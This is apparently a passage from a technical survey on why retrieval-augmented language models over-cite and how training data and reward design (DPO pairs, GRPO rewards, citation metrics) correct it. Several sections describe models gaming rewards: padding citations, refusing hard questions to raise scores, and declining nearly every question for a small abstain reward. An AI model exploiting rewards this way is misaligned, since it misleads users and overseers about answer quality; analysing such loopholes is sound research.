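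These figures don't establish that preference data causes over-citation. The models had no retrieved documents and wrote references from memory, so nobody could count how many documents an answer cited unnecessarily. An average of 0.9 citations per answer may well have been too low. DPO also changes many features of the answers at once, including their length, and it uses no separate reward model, so the rise isn't evidence of what reward models learn.

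Naboulsi concludes that rewards may explain the models' citation habits but that this is unproven, because proving it would require changing the reward during training. A limited search found no experiment comparing models trained with and without a control for citation count. The claim that preference training causes over-citation is therefore an inference from what raters favour and from the rise during DPO.

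To test whether preference data causes over-citation, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same set of preference pairs. For the first copy, the pairs would keep their original citation counts. For the second, they would be reweighted so that preferred and rejected answers have the same number of citations on average. Answer lengths would be balanced in both sets. Both copies would then answer the same questions from the same documents. If only the first copy gave more unnecessary citations than the starting model, and both copies had similar citation recall, the preference data would be the likely cause.

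### Causes that don't involve raters

In each of Naboulsi's three model families, demonstrations added more citations than DPO did. For Tülu 3 8B, demonstrations added 0.62 citations per answer and DPO added 0.49. Part of the increase from demonstrations reflects a raw model learning to follow instructions. But demonstrations can also teach over-citation, because the model learns to reproduce each example answer along with its citation markers. If the example cites "[1][2][3]", the model learns to write "[3]" whether or not a rater would have liked it. Song and colleagues addressed over-citation, among other errors, when they built the training data for Trust-Align.

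Pretraining text may also contribute. Models' preference for "citation needed" sentences, which Ando and Harada suspect comes from Wikipedia, could lead a model to cite too many sentences, but it doesn't explain why a single sentence would get three citations instead of two.

The prompt alone can greatly change how many citations a model gives. Across all of Naboulsi's models and training stages, a neutral prompt produced an average of 0.87 citations per answer. Asking for at least two citations raised the average to 1.48, while asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to 0.97. Telling the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation lowered the average to 0.46. This is stronger causal evidence than the comparison between training stages, because the same models answered the same questions and only the instructions changed.

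RAG prompts often include a similar demand. If every sentence must have a citation, the model has to cite a document even for "The novel still finds new readers", which none of the Maugham documents supports. If the prompt also sets no upper limit on citations, as in *VeriCite*, a model that is unsure which document to cite can comply by citing several.

Some automatic rewards encourage the same hedging. If training rewards only citation recall, citing an extra document can't lower the score, because entailment is monotone. If the new document has a 5% chance of completing the support, citing it raises the expected reward by 0.05. The best strategy is therefore to cite every retrieved document after every sentence.

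Adding a precision score doesn't prevent over-citation if the score treats the cited documents as a group. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a research agent, joins all the excerpts cited for a claim and has a judge score the joined text. For recall, the judge gives 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on whether the text supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. For precision, it gives 1 if the text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Suppose documents 1 and 2 together fully support a claim, but document 1 alone supports it only partly. Then "[1][2]" and "[1][2][3]" should both get full marks, while "[1]" should get 0.5 for recall. Since adding document 3 doesn't change the score, a model that is unsure whether it has enough evidence is safer citing another document. Another part of the reward checks only whether each cited number belongs to a real excerpt, so it doesn't discourage the extra citation.

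A model that receives more search results has more documents it could cite. In the data that Miroyan and colleagues collected, models cited more sources when they were set to use a larger search context. The larger setting also raised the average win rate of Perplexity's sonar-pro from 57.6% to 63.9%, but it made no significant difference for GPT-4o. Sonar-pro's gain doesn't show that users wanted the extra citations, because the larger context may have improved the answers themselves.

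A model can also cite fewer sources without losing votes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, cited fewer sources than comparable models without this step. Perplexity's sonar-reasoning won 60.1% of its comparisons, while sonar won 55.8%. With a large search context, the figures were 66.6% and 63.7%. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the reasoning step filters out irrelevant sources.

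### Finding the cause in a particular system

Developers can test several of these causes without retraining the model. The tests need to use the same questions and retrieved documents each time, and measure both surplus citations per supported statement and citation recall.

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. If the model cites fewer unnecessary documents when the builder drops the rule that every sentence needs a citation, or asks for the smallest sufficient set, the instructions were at least partly responsible. The builder can next remove documents that no answer needs from the search results, such as document 3 in the Maugham example. If the model then cites only "[1][2]", better filtering of the search results may solve the problem. If it starts citing another unnecessary document instead, the over-citation probably comes from training.

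Builders who trained the model themselves can run the same questions on saved copies from each training stage. The likely cause of surplus citations is the example answers if the surplus first appears after training on demonstrations, and the preference pairs or the reward if it grows during preference training. Builders can also test a reward model by scoring two copies of an answer that differ only in their citations, "[1][2]" in one and "[1][2][3]" in the other, where the third document is unnecessary. If the second copy consistently scores higher, the reward model is rewarding the unnecessary citation. The test should also include a copy that cites only "[1]", because a reward model that favours short citation lists would give that copy the highest score.

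## Building training examples that teach accurate citation

If a model over-cites or cites the wrong documents, developers can train it on examples of better citation. Writing these by hand is expensive because someone has to check every answer against its documents, so researchers generate most of them automatically. The model usually learns first to reproduce good answers, through supervised fine-tuning, and then to favour good answers over worse ones, through preference training, usually DPO.

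Another advantage of generated pairs is that the two answers can be identical except for their citations. Answers that people compare usually differ in many ways, so Hou and colleagues had to use a statistical model to estimate how much the citations mattered.

### Turning one good answer into four bad ones

Data augmentation means making new training examples by altering existing ones. In A3, Wang and colleagues apply it to citations in four steps. Here is how the steps would work for the question about Maugham's age, starting with documents 1 and 2 and the answer "Maugham was 45 when he published The Moon and Sixpence [1][2]."

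1. Score the answer's citations with an entailment judge, and discard the answer if the score is too low.
2. Add irrelevant documents. Here these are document 3, on Syrie Maugham, and a passage about a goalball player, the kind of random text that appears in A3's own examples.
3. Shuffle the documents and renumber the citations. If the new order is goalball player, biography, novel, Syrie Maugham, the biography moves from 1 to 2 and the novel from 2 to 3. The citation "[1][2]" becomes "[2][3]".
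4. Make worse versions of the answer and pair each one with the good answer.

Irrelevant documents prepare the model for real search results, which usually contain some. Without shuffling, the supporting documents would always come first, and the model could learn to cite low numbers without reading the documents. Renumbering is easy to get wrong. If the software left the citation as "[1][2]", the supposedly good answer would cite the goalball player and omit the novel, and training would reward incorrect citations.

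With the new numbers, the preferred answer in every pair is "Maugham was 45 when he published The Moon and Sixpence [2][3]." The worse versions are:

| Change | Worse version | Error it trains against |
|---|---|---|
| Add a random citation | Same sentence, "[2][3][4]" | Over-citation |
| Remove a needed citation | Same sentence, "[2]" | Under-citation |
| Swap a needed citation for a random one | Same sentence, "[2][4]" | Citation mismatch |
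| Answer from the irrelevant documents alone | "Syrie Maugham was born on 10 July 1879 [4]" | Following an irrelevant document |

For the last kind, the software hides the biography and the novel and has a language model answer from whatever is left.

DPO then minimizes the following loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]).

Here w is the preferred answer and l the worse one, π is an answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the frozen copy, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), and β is a constant the builder chooses. In the first pair, the probabilities of everything up to "[3]" cancel out. Suppose the frozen copy then ends the sentence with probability 0.6 and adds "[4]" with probability 0.3, and that after training the model's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. The difference in square brackets is log(0.8/0.6) − log(0.1/0.3), or about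 1.39. With β set to 0.5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41, and the model has learned only to stop citing sooner.

The training pairs need to include both added and removed citations. A model trained only on pairs with added citations could lower its loss by citing less everywhere, whatever the documents contained, and pairs with removed citations penalize that shortcut.

Random changes can also produce a correct answer with the wrong label. If the original documents 4 and 5 were in the set, a swap might turn "[1][2]" into "[4][5]", which also supports the sentence. This is unlikely when the extra documents come from unrelated articles. A builder can still catch such cases by rerunning the entailment judge after each removal or swap and discarding any pair in which the worse answer is still supported.

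### How A3 generated its good answers

Wang and colleagues had few well-cited answers to start from, so they used GPT-4 to write them. When they gave it randomly chosen documents, the answers usually cited only one. They therefore grouped documents using WikiGraphs, a dataset that links Wikipedia articles through relationships between people, places and other entities. Half of the groups contained one document and half contained several. For a single document, GPT-4 wrote a summary to serve as the answer and then a question to fit it. For several documents, it wrote questions that connected them and answers with citations.

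This produced 31,823 samples. Wang and colleagues scored each one with ALCE's citation precision and recall, using the entailment model TRUE as the judge, and kept the 13,225 with a citation F1 of at least 0.9. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on these, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The table shows the results on ASQA, along with those from training on HAGRID, an earlier set of 3,214 examples.

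| Model | Citation recall | Citation precision | Exact-match correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 2.4 | 4.1 | 27.2 |
| Trained on HAGRID | 49.7 | 50.3 | 28.6 |
| A3, supervised | 80.0 | 79.8 | 31.3 |
| A3, supervised and preference | 82.7 | 83.2 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 73.0 | 76.5 | 41.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the supervised stage. Preference training added about 3 points on ASQA but more on ELI5, where it raised recall from 40.4 to 48.8 and precision from 40.2 to 51.8.

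The trained model cited better than GPT-4 but gave fewer correct answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model is too small to match GPT-4 on correctness. Preference training raised Llama's accuracy on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, from 35.8% to 50.0%. But when the team trained Mistral-7B the same way, its citation precision on ELI5 rose from 36.9 to 68.9 while its correctness fell from 8.6 to 6.0. A model can improve its citation score by leaving out claims that are hard to support, so a builder should check correctness after each training stage.

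### Which parts of A3 mattered

Filtering the training data mattered a great deal. With Llama-2-7B, only a high filtering threshold improved on unfiltered data, even though it left fewer examples. The share of irrelevant citations in the trained model's answers fell by about 7% when the team added noisy documents, and by about 27% when it also filtered the data. Gains from adding more data levelled off after about 5,000 supervised examples and 9,000 preference pairs.

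The choice of source documents greatly affected over-citation. In an earlier version, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write a new question about passages that a retriever had found for an existing query. The resulting model had a recall of 73.0 but a precision of 51.9. With linked Wikipedia documents instead, recall was 73.2 and precision 72.7. Passages retrieved for one query often repeat each other, which probably led GPT-4 to cite several where one was enough. Documents that each contribute a different fact make better examples.

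The team also tried the method on research papers from arXiv. Only 1,275 of 19,924 generated samples passed the filter, but adding them to the Wikipedia examples raised recall to 84.1 and precision to 83.9 after preference training.

In another test on the combined data, recall after supervised training was 81.5 when the noisy documents came from the same broad field as the relevant papers, and 77.2 when they came from the same narrow subfield. Wang and colleagues conclude that noise can be too similar to the evidence. One possible reason is that papers on nearly the same subject sometimes support the answer, which makes the labels wrong. But the research papers made up less than 9% of the training examples, so some of the 4-point gap may be due to chance.

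### Using a model's own mistakes

Song and colleagues had published a different design, Trust-Align, in 2024. They started with about 10,000 questions from the training sets of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, favouring those that seemed hard to answer without documents. For each question, they found five passages that covered the known correct claims as well as the top 100 search results did. They then combined relevant and irrelevant passages in different proportions and shuffled them to make about 70,000 sets, each containing a question and its documents. In some sets, every passage resembled the relevant ones but supported no correct claim, so the preferred response was a refusal.

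For the other sets, GPT-4 wrote an answer from the list of correct claims and tagged each sentence with the claims it used. Software then replaced the tags with citations, using a greedy search for the smallest group of documents that covered the sentence's claims. If documents 4 and 5 both gave Maugham's age, the preferred answer would cite only one of them. Of these methods, this one comes closest to teaching minimal citation.

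The weakness is that the judge tested each document separately. If the search returned only documents 1 and 2, neither would count as supporting "45", the question would count as unanswerable, and the preferred response would be a refusal. The preferred answers cite several documents in one sentence only where different documents support different claims, so they don't teach a model to combine two documents to support one claim.

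The worse answer in each Trust-Align pair contains errors that a model actually made. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the source datasets, ran it on all 70,000 sets and found errors in 40,985 responses. Of these, 12,656 had over-citation and 9,592 had improper citation, where the cited documents don't support the statement. Some responses had several kinds of error. The team ranked the responses by severity and kept roughly the worst half, which left about 19,000 pairs.

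That ranking tends to leave out mildly over-cited answers. A wrongly refused question scores 0.5 for severity, while an over-cited answer scores 0.34 × (1 − precision). An answer citing "[1][2][3]" for Maugham's age has a precision of 2/3, so it scores about 0.11 and would probably not be selected if it had no other fault.

Song and colleagues compared DPO on these pairs with supervised training on the preferred answers alone. For Llama-3-8B on ASQA, citation F1 was 81.0 after supervised training and 88.3 after DPO. Across nine models and three datasets, DPO gave a higher citation F1 in 25 of 27 cases. However, the DPO version of Llama-3-8B answered only 56% of the ASQA questions, while the supervised version answered 69%. The documents contained answers to 64%. The citation score covers only the questions a model answers, so part of the gain may come from refusing difficult ones.

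It is also unclear whether the citation errors themselves did the teaching. Song and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B without each type of error in turn and measured citation F1:

| Training pairs | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 83.9 | 51.3 | 48.4 |
| Without citation errors | 81.5 | 46.9 | 42.8 |
| Without wrong answers | 81.2 | 46.2 | 38.3 |
| Without refusal errors | 81.9 | 48.1 | 41.2 |

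Removing wrong answers from the training data hurt citation quality more than removing citation errors did. Having less data could explain some of this, but more data didn't reliably help. When the team trained Llama-3-8B on the worst quarter of the errors instead of the worst half, its Trust-Score, which averages answer, refusal and citation quality, improved on QAMPARI and ELI5. The variety and severity of the errors seem to matter more than their number.

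### Other ways to make the pairs

FRONT, the method from *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, trains a model to copy out supporting quotes before it answers. Its roughly 8,000 examples are answers that ChatGPT wrote and an automatic filter approved. The preference stage, which uses DPO, trains the model to prefer each of these to an answer that a weaker model, such as Llama-2-7B, wrote to the same question. Citation F1 for Llama-2-7B on ELI5 was 41.2 after ordinary supervised training, 46.2 when the model also learned to quote, and 56.9 after DPO. Correctness changed by less than a point on that dataset. These pairs are easy to produce, but the two answers also differ in content and wording, so the pairs don't isolate the effect of citations.

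Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*, instead instruct a model to write statements with specific errors. The model invents a fact, mixes up facts from different documents, leaves out a key point or relies on an unhelpful document. Their method, APO, trains Llama-2-13B first on 6,330 examples from existing datasets and then on 95,263 generated pairs, each of which compares one of these worse statements with a better one. This raised citation F1 on ASQA from 63.5 to 71.2, while comparing whole answers raised it only to 67.1, presumably because comparing single statements directs the training at the sentence with the error.

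Preference training did not improve citations on every dataset. On ELI5, supervised training on APO's preferred statements alone gave a citation F1 of 32.5, compared with 25.2 for the full method, although the supervised model's answers were less correct.

The most precise training pairs come from *PA-RAG* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2024). A partly trained Llama-2-7B writes an answer, and TRUE finds a faulty citation in it. If the cited documents don't support the claim, software tries every combination of the available documents until one does. If they do support it, the software checks the citations one by one and removes the irrelevant ones. The input for each training pair is the question, the documents and the answer up to the faulty citation. The preferred continuation is the corrected citation, and the rejected one is the original citation.

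Wu and colleagues used the same pairs for all three models that they trained, and left them until last, after supervised training and two other preference stages. One of those taught the model to include every answer that the documents contained, and the other taught it to ignore noisy documents. For Llama-3-8B on ASQA, the results were:

| After this stage | Citation recall | Citation precision | Correctness |
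|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 50.2 | 51.7 | 34.8 |
| Supervised training | 76.8 | 71.7 | 38.5 |
| Pairs on complete answers | 82.5 | 72.8 | 44.2 |
| Pairs on noisy documents | 81.2 | 74.7 | 47.4 |
| Pairs on citations | 82.0 | 79.9 | 47.0 |

The citation pairs raised precision by about 5 points and hardly changed anything else. This is the clearest evidence from any of these methods that training on corrected citations reduces irrelevant ones. The pairs had a small drawback on two of the other three datasets. On Natural Questions, for example, precision rose by 3.7 points but recall fell by 1.7, so the model apparently dropped some necessary citations.

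The order of the training stages also mattered. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the pairs on noisy documents straight after supervised training, its correctness on ASQA fell from 38.0 to 25.9. When the pairs on complete answers came first, correctness rose to 46.4. They argue that a model has to learn to use documents before it can learn which ones to ignore.

The next table shows citation F1 on ASQA for the five methods immediately before and after preference training or, for PA-RAG, the citation stage.

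| Method | Source of the worse answers | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | Random changes, and answers from irrelevant documents | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| Trust-Align | Errors by a fine-tuned model | Llama-3-8B | 81.0 | 88.3 |
| FRONT | Answers by a weaker model | Llama-2-7B | 67.4 | 73.6 |
| APO | Errors made on request | Llama-2-13B | 63.5 | 71.2 |
| PA-RAG | Errors by a partly trained Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | 77.8 | 80.9 |

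Ranking the methods by the size of their gains would be unfair because the models started from different scores. It would also be unfair because only Trust-Align trains its models to refuse, and refusals affect which answers count.

### When the preferred answer over-cites

In preference training, a model can learn to over-cite from the preferred answers as easily as from human raters. APO is the clearest example. Before a model writes the preferred version of a supported statement, the software searches the retrieved documents for others that also support it and adds them to the citations. "Maugham was 45 [4]" would become "Maugham was 45 [4][5]", and the model would learn to cite both documents. This suits a builder who wants corroboration but works against minimal citation.

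A3's filter also lets some over-citation through. If an answer has perfect recall, an F1 of 0.9 requires a precision of only about 0.82. An answer with ten citations can therefore contain an irrelevant one and still pass with an F1 of 0.95. A single sentence that cites "[1][2][3]" would fail, but one that cites "[4][5]" would pass because ALCE's precision doesn't penalize redundant citations. PA-RAG uses the same definition of irrelevance, so its repair step also leaves "[4][5]" unchanged.

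A builder who wants minimal citations can run the one-by-one deletion procedure on every preferred answer before adding noise. Restoring the deleted citations then produces realistic worse answers with no extra work. For example, if the procedure reduces "[4][5]" to "[4]", the version with "[4]" becomes the preferred answer and the version with "[4][5]" the worse one.

### Errors that the judge passes on

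The judge's accuracy limits how well the filter works. Three students examined 100 samples from A3's dataset and found that 78 had enough evidence for their answers. Roughly one example in five may therefore teach the model to cite insufficient evidence, although Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign of high quality.

Wrongly rejected examples do less visible harm. Entailment models are weakest when several documents have to be combined, so a strict filter is likely to remove good examples of that kind. A model trained on the rest would see many sentences with one citation but few like the Maugham sentence. In PA-RAG's supervised data, 71% to 72% of claims cite a single document. This doesn't prove that the filter removed too much, because many claims need only one. A builder can find out by hand-checking a sample of the rejected examples that cite several documents.

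A3, Trust-Align and PA-RAG also use TRUE both to build their data and to score the results, so a model could learn to fit TRUE's mistakes. As with the answers that Gao and colleagues selected by the judge's scores, the gains are probably smaller than measured, but they aren't entirely an artefact. FRONT and APO selected their training data with other judges and still gained 6 to 8 points on ASQA when scored with TRUE. When Wang and colleagues repeated their filtering with a different entailment model, ModernBERT, recall in the main comparison fell by half a point and precision rose slightly. Human ratings of the trained models' citations are still needed.

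### Random errors and real ones

Random corruptions are often too easy to spot. A model needs little training to recognize that a passage about a goalball player has nothing to do with Maugham. Real over-citation tends to involve documents close to the subject, such as a review of *The Moon and Sixpence* that never mentions Maugham's age. Training on random corruptions may not help a model avoid citing such documents.

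The builder can choose harder documents, as Song and colleagues did for their unanswerable questions, or collect errors that a model made, as in Trust-Align and PA-RAG. Both options depend more on the judge, because a near miss is harder to label than a random passage. Real errors also go out of date. Those in Trust-Align and PA-RAG came from versions of Llama-2-7B, and a stronger model may no longer make them.

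None of the five papers compares random corruptions with the model's own errors using the same model and the same preferred answers, so it is plausible but unproven that the model's own errors work better. A fair test would train one copy of a model on pairs with random corruptions and another on an equal number of pairs with the model's own errors, then have people rate the citations of both.

### Training newer models

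All five methods date from 2024 and 2025, and their main experiments used models with no more than 13 billion parameters. The best evidence that the approach works on larger models comes from Song and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on their preferred answers, without DPO. Its citation F1 rose from 73.7 to 87.5 on ASQA and from 37.7 to 56.1 on ELI5. The share of ELI5 questions it answered fell from 66% to 26%, close to the 21% that were answerable from the documents.

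The nearest successor from 2026 appears to be Ando and Harada's work, which used DPO to change which sentences models treat as needing a citation. They recommend training and testing citation behaviour explicitly instead of expecting it to emerge from pretraining. But their preference pairs don't teach a model which documents to cite.

For current models, the most useful pairs may be those that train against under-citation, since even GPT-5.2 often left out part of the evidence when Buchmann and Gurevych tested it on chains of documents. In the question about the coup in Kinshasa, random removal would delete the report of the coup as often as the page that identifies the capital. Models tend to omit the page about the capital, so a pair built from a model's own error would usually target that page.

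## Rewarding good citations during training

Training on preference pairs uses answers collected in advance, whereas reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes during training, so it corrects the model's current errors. For each question, the model writes several answers and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model writes the next batch.

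Many recent methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares answers to the same question. The adjustment for answer i depends on

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where Rᵢ is the answer's reward. Answers with a positive A become more likely. Suppose four answers about Maugham's age cite "[1][2]", "[1][2][3]", "[1]" and "[3]" and receive rewards of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. The average is 0.45, so training encourages "[1][2][3]" as well as "[1][2]". It starts to discourage the over-cited answer only when the group's average rises above 0.8.

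### Separate rewards for claims, sentences and citations

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained Llama-2-7B with three rewards. The model gained 0.2 points for each known correct claim in its answer, each sentence that its citations fully supported, and each citation that passed ALCE's precision test, and lost 0.2 for each failure. The method applied a citation's reward at its closing bracket and a sentence's reward at its last token, which tied each of these penalties to a specific citation or sentence.

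The team first trained the model to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers. It then used these rewards for reinforcement learning and for rejection sampling, in which the model extends several drafts sentence by sentence, the software keeps the drafts with the highest total reward, and the model trains on the best finished answer. For comparison, the team trained a version that received only one total reward per answer.

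| Training | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating ChatGPT | 74.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| + reinforcement learning | 76.3 | 72.4 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| + rejection sampling | 76.7 | 74.4 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| + both | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |
| + both, one reward per answer | 74.9 | 69.4 | 55.6 | 50.6 |

Separate rewards improved precision most. The entailment model TRUE both supplied the rewards for rejection sampling and scored the results, so human raters would probably find smaller gains.

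The model did worse on whatever the rewards left out. When Huang and colleagues removed both citation rewards from rejection sampling, citation recall on ASQA fell from 77.7 to 49.5, and the answers grew longer. When they removed the correctness reward instead, citations improved slightly on ASQA and ELI5, but the share of correct answers the model found on QAMPARI fell from 17.5% to 12.6%.

The team also inspected 30 answers from the best model, ten from each dataset. Of the citation errors, 63.16% were misreadings of the cited passages, 31.58% were redundant citations and 5.26% were mixed-up passage numbers. These percentages fit 19 errors, six of them redundant citations. With so few cases, the true share of redundant citations could be from about 15% to 55%.

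A "redundant" citation here is one that points to an irrelevant passage. In the team's example, the model explained spin in quantum mechanics from memory and cited two passages that don't mention spin states. This is a citation mismatch, because the sentence would still lack support without the citations.

The reward also encourages over-citation, because it adds up the points for citations instead of averaging them. "Maugham was 45 [4]" earns 0.2 for the supported sentence and 0.2 for the citation. Citing "[4][5]" earns another 0.2, because document 5 also supports the sentence on its own. If ten documents gave his age, citing all ten would earn 2.2 points.

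### Rewarding only necessary citations

*Think&Cite* (2024), which uses rewards to guide a search through possible answers, closes this loophole with a stricter rule. A citation scores 1 only if the cited documents together support the sentence and would stop supporting it without that citation. If documents 4 and 5 each support the sentence on their own, "[4]" scores 1, but both citations in "[4][5]" score 0. If adding documents never removes support, a sentence's citations all score 1 only when they form a minimal sufficient set.

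However, the rule is harsh on redundant citations. A sentence that cites "[4][5]" has a precision of 0 and therefore an F1 of 0, the same as one that cites only the irrelevant "[3]". A model trained on this score alone would get no credit for finding good evidence if it cited that evidence twice.

*SelfCite* (2025) needs no entailment judge, because it uses the model's own probabilities. Let C be all the text given to the model, E the cited part and r the statement. The reward adds two quantities:

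- Necessity is log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E), which is how much the statement's probability falls when the cited text is removed.
- Sufficiency is log p(r | E) − log p(r | C), which is how well the probability holds up when only the cited text remains.

The term log p(r | C) cancels, leaving

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

Suppose the model has documents 1, 2 and 3. It gives the Maugham sentence a probability of 0.8 when documents 1 and 2 are in its context and 0.1 when neither is. Citing "[1][2]" gets a reward of log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.08. If document 3 doesn't affect these probabilities, citing "[1][2][3]" gets the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't discourage an irrelevant citation unless the extra text makes the sentence less probable.

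SelfCite applies this reward without full reinforcement learning. The model proposes up to ten sets of citations for each statement, and the software keeps the set with the highest reward. On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long texts, this raised the average citation F1 of LongCite-8B from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer the selected citations to its original ones gave 77.9, and doing both gave 79.1. GPT-4o judged the results, so the gains can't come from fitting the evaluator's mistakes. Answer correctness hardly changed.

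These experiments also give the clearest evidence that a model can learn to add unnecessary citations. The selected citations were slightly longer than the originals, so a model trained on the pairs could simply learn to cite more. To prevent this, the team added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until both sides of each pair cited the same number of sentences. The table shows the effect on HotpotQA.

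| Model | Recall | Precision | Average citation length (tokens, all datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| Trained on unbalanced pairs | 64.4 | 62.9 | 152.9 |
| Trained on balanced pairs | 69.4 | 82.3 | 105.7 |

Balancing the pairs raised precision by 19 points without reducing recall, but it didn't remove the tendency completely. With 8,000 balanced training examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195.2 tokens and precision fell to 75.3.

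### Rewards for research agents

Research agents need more complicated rewards because they search repeatedly and write long reports. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent mainly on rubrics, which are lists of things a good report should contain. Their reward is

0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching.

The citation part of the reward adapts *DR Tulu*'s method of judging all of a claim's sources together, so an irrelevant source can go undetected among relevant ones. A language model also decides whether each uncited claim needs a citation, and scores the claim 0 if it does. This stops the agent from improving its score by leaving citations out.

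Another term rewards the number of distinct sources, up to six. If a report has two valid sources and adds four irrelevant ones, its total reward can rise by about 0.011, as long as the pooled text still looks relevant and the other terms don't change. This increase is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so small differences matter when the reports are otherwise equally good.

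Reinforcement learning raised the agent's citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2 from 83.9 to 91.5 and its recall from 61.4 to 72.2. DR Tulu reached a precision of 88.6 and a recall of 73.7, using about 13 times as much computing time for reinforcement learning. The agent evidently didn't fill its reports with irrelevant sources, though this benchmark doesn't detect when several sources support the same claim. Zhu and colleagues' main ablations change the rubrics, so they don't show how much the citation reward contributed.

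Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, penalize padding directly, to stop an agent from citing every document it retrieves. A judge compares the citations with a list of the evidence each question requires. It scores how much of the list they cover and how many are irrelevant or repeat one another. After standardizing each score within the group of answers, the team combines them as

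2 × correctness + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy.

If every answer in a group covers the evidence equally well, the redundancy penalty favours the shortest adequate citation list. The main results concern correct answers and refusals, so the penalty's effect on over-citation is unknown.

Two other designs use simpler rules. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents for peer review, subtracts 0.6 for duplicate entries in the reference list and penalizes more than 3.5 citations per source. These rules need no judge, but they can't detect a long list of different, irrelevant sources. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds its reward for well-cited reasoning only when the final answer is correct. If the final answer is wrong, an agent gets no reward for "Maugham was 46 [6]", even though document 6 supports it, so it learns nothing about citing from questions it always gets wrong.

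*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids padding by allowing only one citation. It hides a citation in a scientific passage and has a 4-billion-parameter model search for the missing paper. The reward is 1 if the model selects that paper and 0 otherwise. After training on 350 passages, the model found the right paper for 59.8% of 299 test passages, up from 49.4%. The model can select only papers that its search has returned, so it can't invent one. But a different paper that supports the passage equally well also gets a reward of 0, and this reward can't teach a model to combine sources.

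### How a reward can pay for padding

A reward that counts citations without checking their relevance is easy to exploit. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained legal reasoning models with a reward that encouraged citations, which raised the number of recognizable citations per answer from 0.056 to 0.609. The case name *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times in a small set of answers, which suggests a memorized pattern.

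Checking that references exist helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student report for a Stanford course, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical questions with references from memory. A program looked up each reference in scholarly databases. The main term of the reward was

(valid − 2 × invalid) / N,

where N is the number of references. A smaller term penalized uncited sentences, and an answer with no references scored −1.

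This calculation illustrates the main term's weakness and isn't a result from the report. An answer with three real references and one invented one scores (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25. Adding four real but irrelevant references raises the score to (7 − 2)/8 = 0.625, although the answer is no better supported and still contains the invented reference. Deleting the invented reference instead would raise the score to 1, but the model may be unable to identify it.

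Padding an answer with extra references raises the score only if the model can recall real references reliably. If an extra reference has probability p of being real, it contributes p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average, so it improves a score of 0.25 only if p exceeds 0.75. Goyal's model was far less reliable than that. Training reduced the share of invented references from 85.5% to 76.7%, so fewer than a quarter were real even at the end. That may be why Goyal's audit found no citation stuffing, and why the average number of references rose only from 7.2 to 7.7.

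The incentive also affected which papers the model cited. After training, it more often named the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose papers are probably easier to remember. Asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the trained model cited well-known papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, whereas the untrained model had cited a study on the liver. Goyal acknowledges that the reward measures whether a cited paper exists, not whether it is relevant.

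The reward also favoured citing nothing, since an answer without references would have received −1, while the trained model averaged −1.31. The model apparently never learned this, perhaps because it almost always included references. Zhang and colleagues show how quickly a model can exploit such an option. When they offered a fixed reward of just 0.05 for declining to answer, a model trained without prior demonstrations declined 99.9% of the questions.

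### Removing the incentive

For references written from memory, the simplest fix is to count a real but irrelevant reference as invalid. Giving it zero credit isn't enough, because adding irrelevant references would then raise a negative average. An answer with one good reference (+1) and three invented ones (−2 each) scores (1 − 6)/4 = −1.25. Adding four irrelevant references worth zero raises the score to −5/8, or about −0.63, but if each counts as −2, the score falls to −13/8, or about −1.63. The drawback is that a program can no longer settle every case by looking up the reference, because someone or something has to judge relevance.

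For answers based on retrieved documents, a builder can reward full support and subtract a penalty for surplus citations:

reward = 1 − c × surplus if the citations support the sentence, and 0 otherwise.

With a penalty of c = 0.2 for each surplus citation, "[1][2]" and "[4]" receive a reward of 1, "[1][2][3]" and "[4][5]" receive 0.8, and "[1]" receives 0. Unlike the rule in *Think&Cite*, this reward still gives substantial credit for sufficient but redundant evidence. The penalty needs a cap, because five surplus citations would otherwise cancel the reward for support.

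The penalty encourages some under-citation when the model is unsure. Suppose the other citations are either exactly sufficient or lack only document d, and the probability that d is needed is q. Citing d earns q + (1 − q)(1 − c) on average, and omitting it earns 1 − q. Citing is better only if

q > c/(1 + c).

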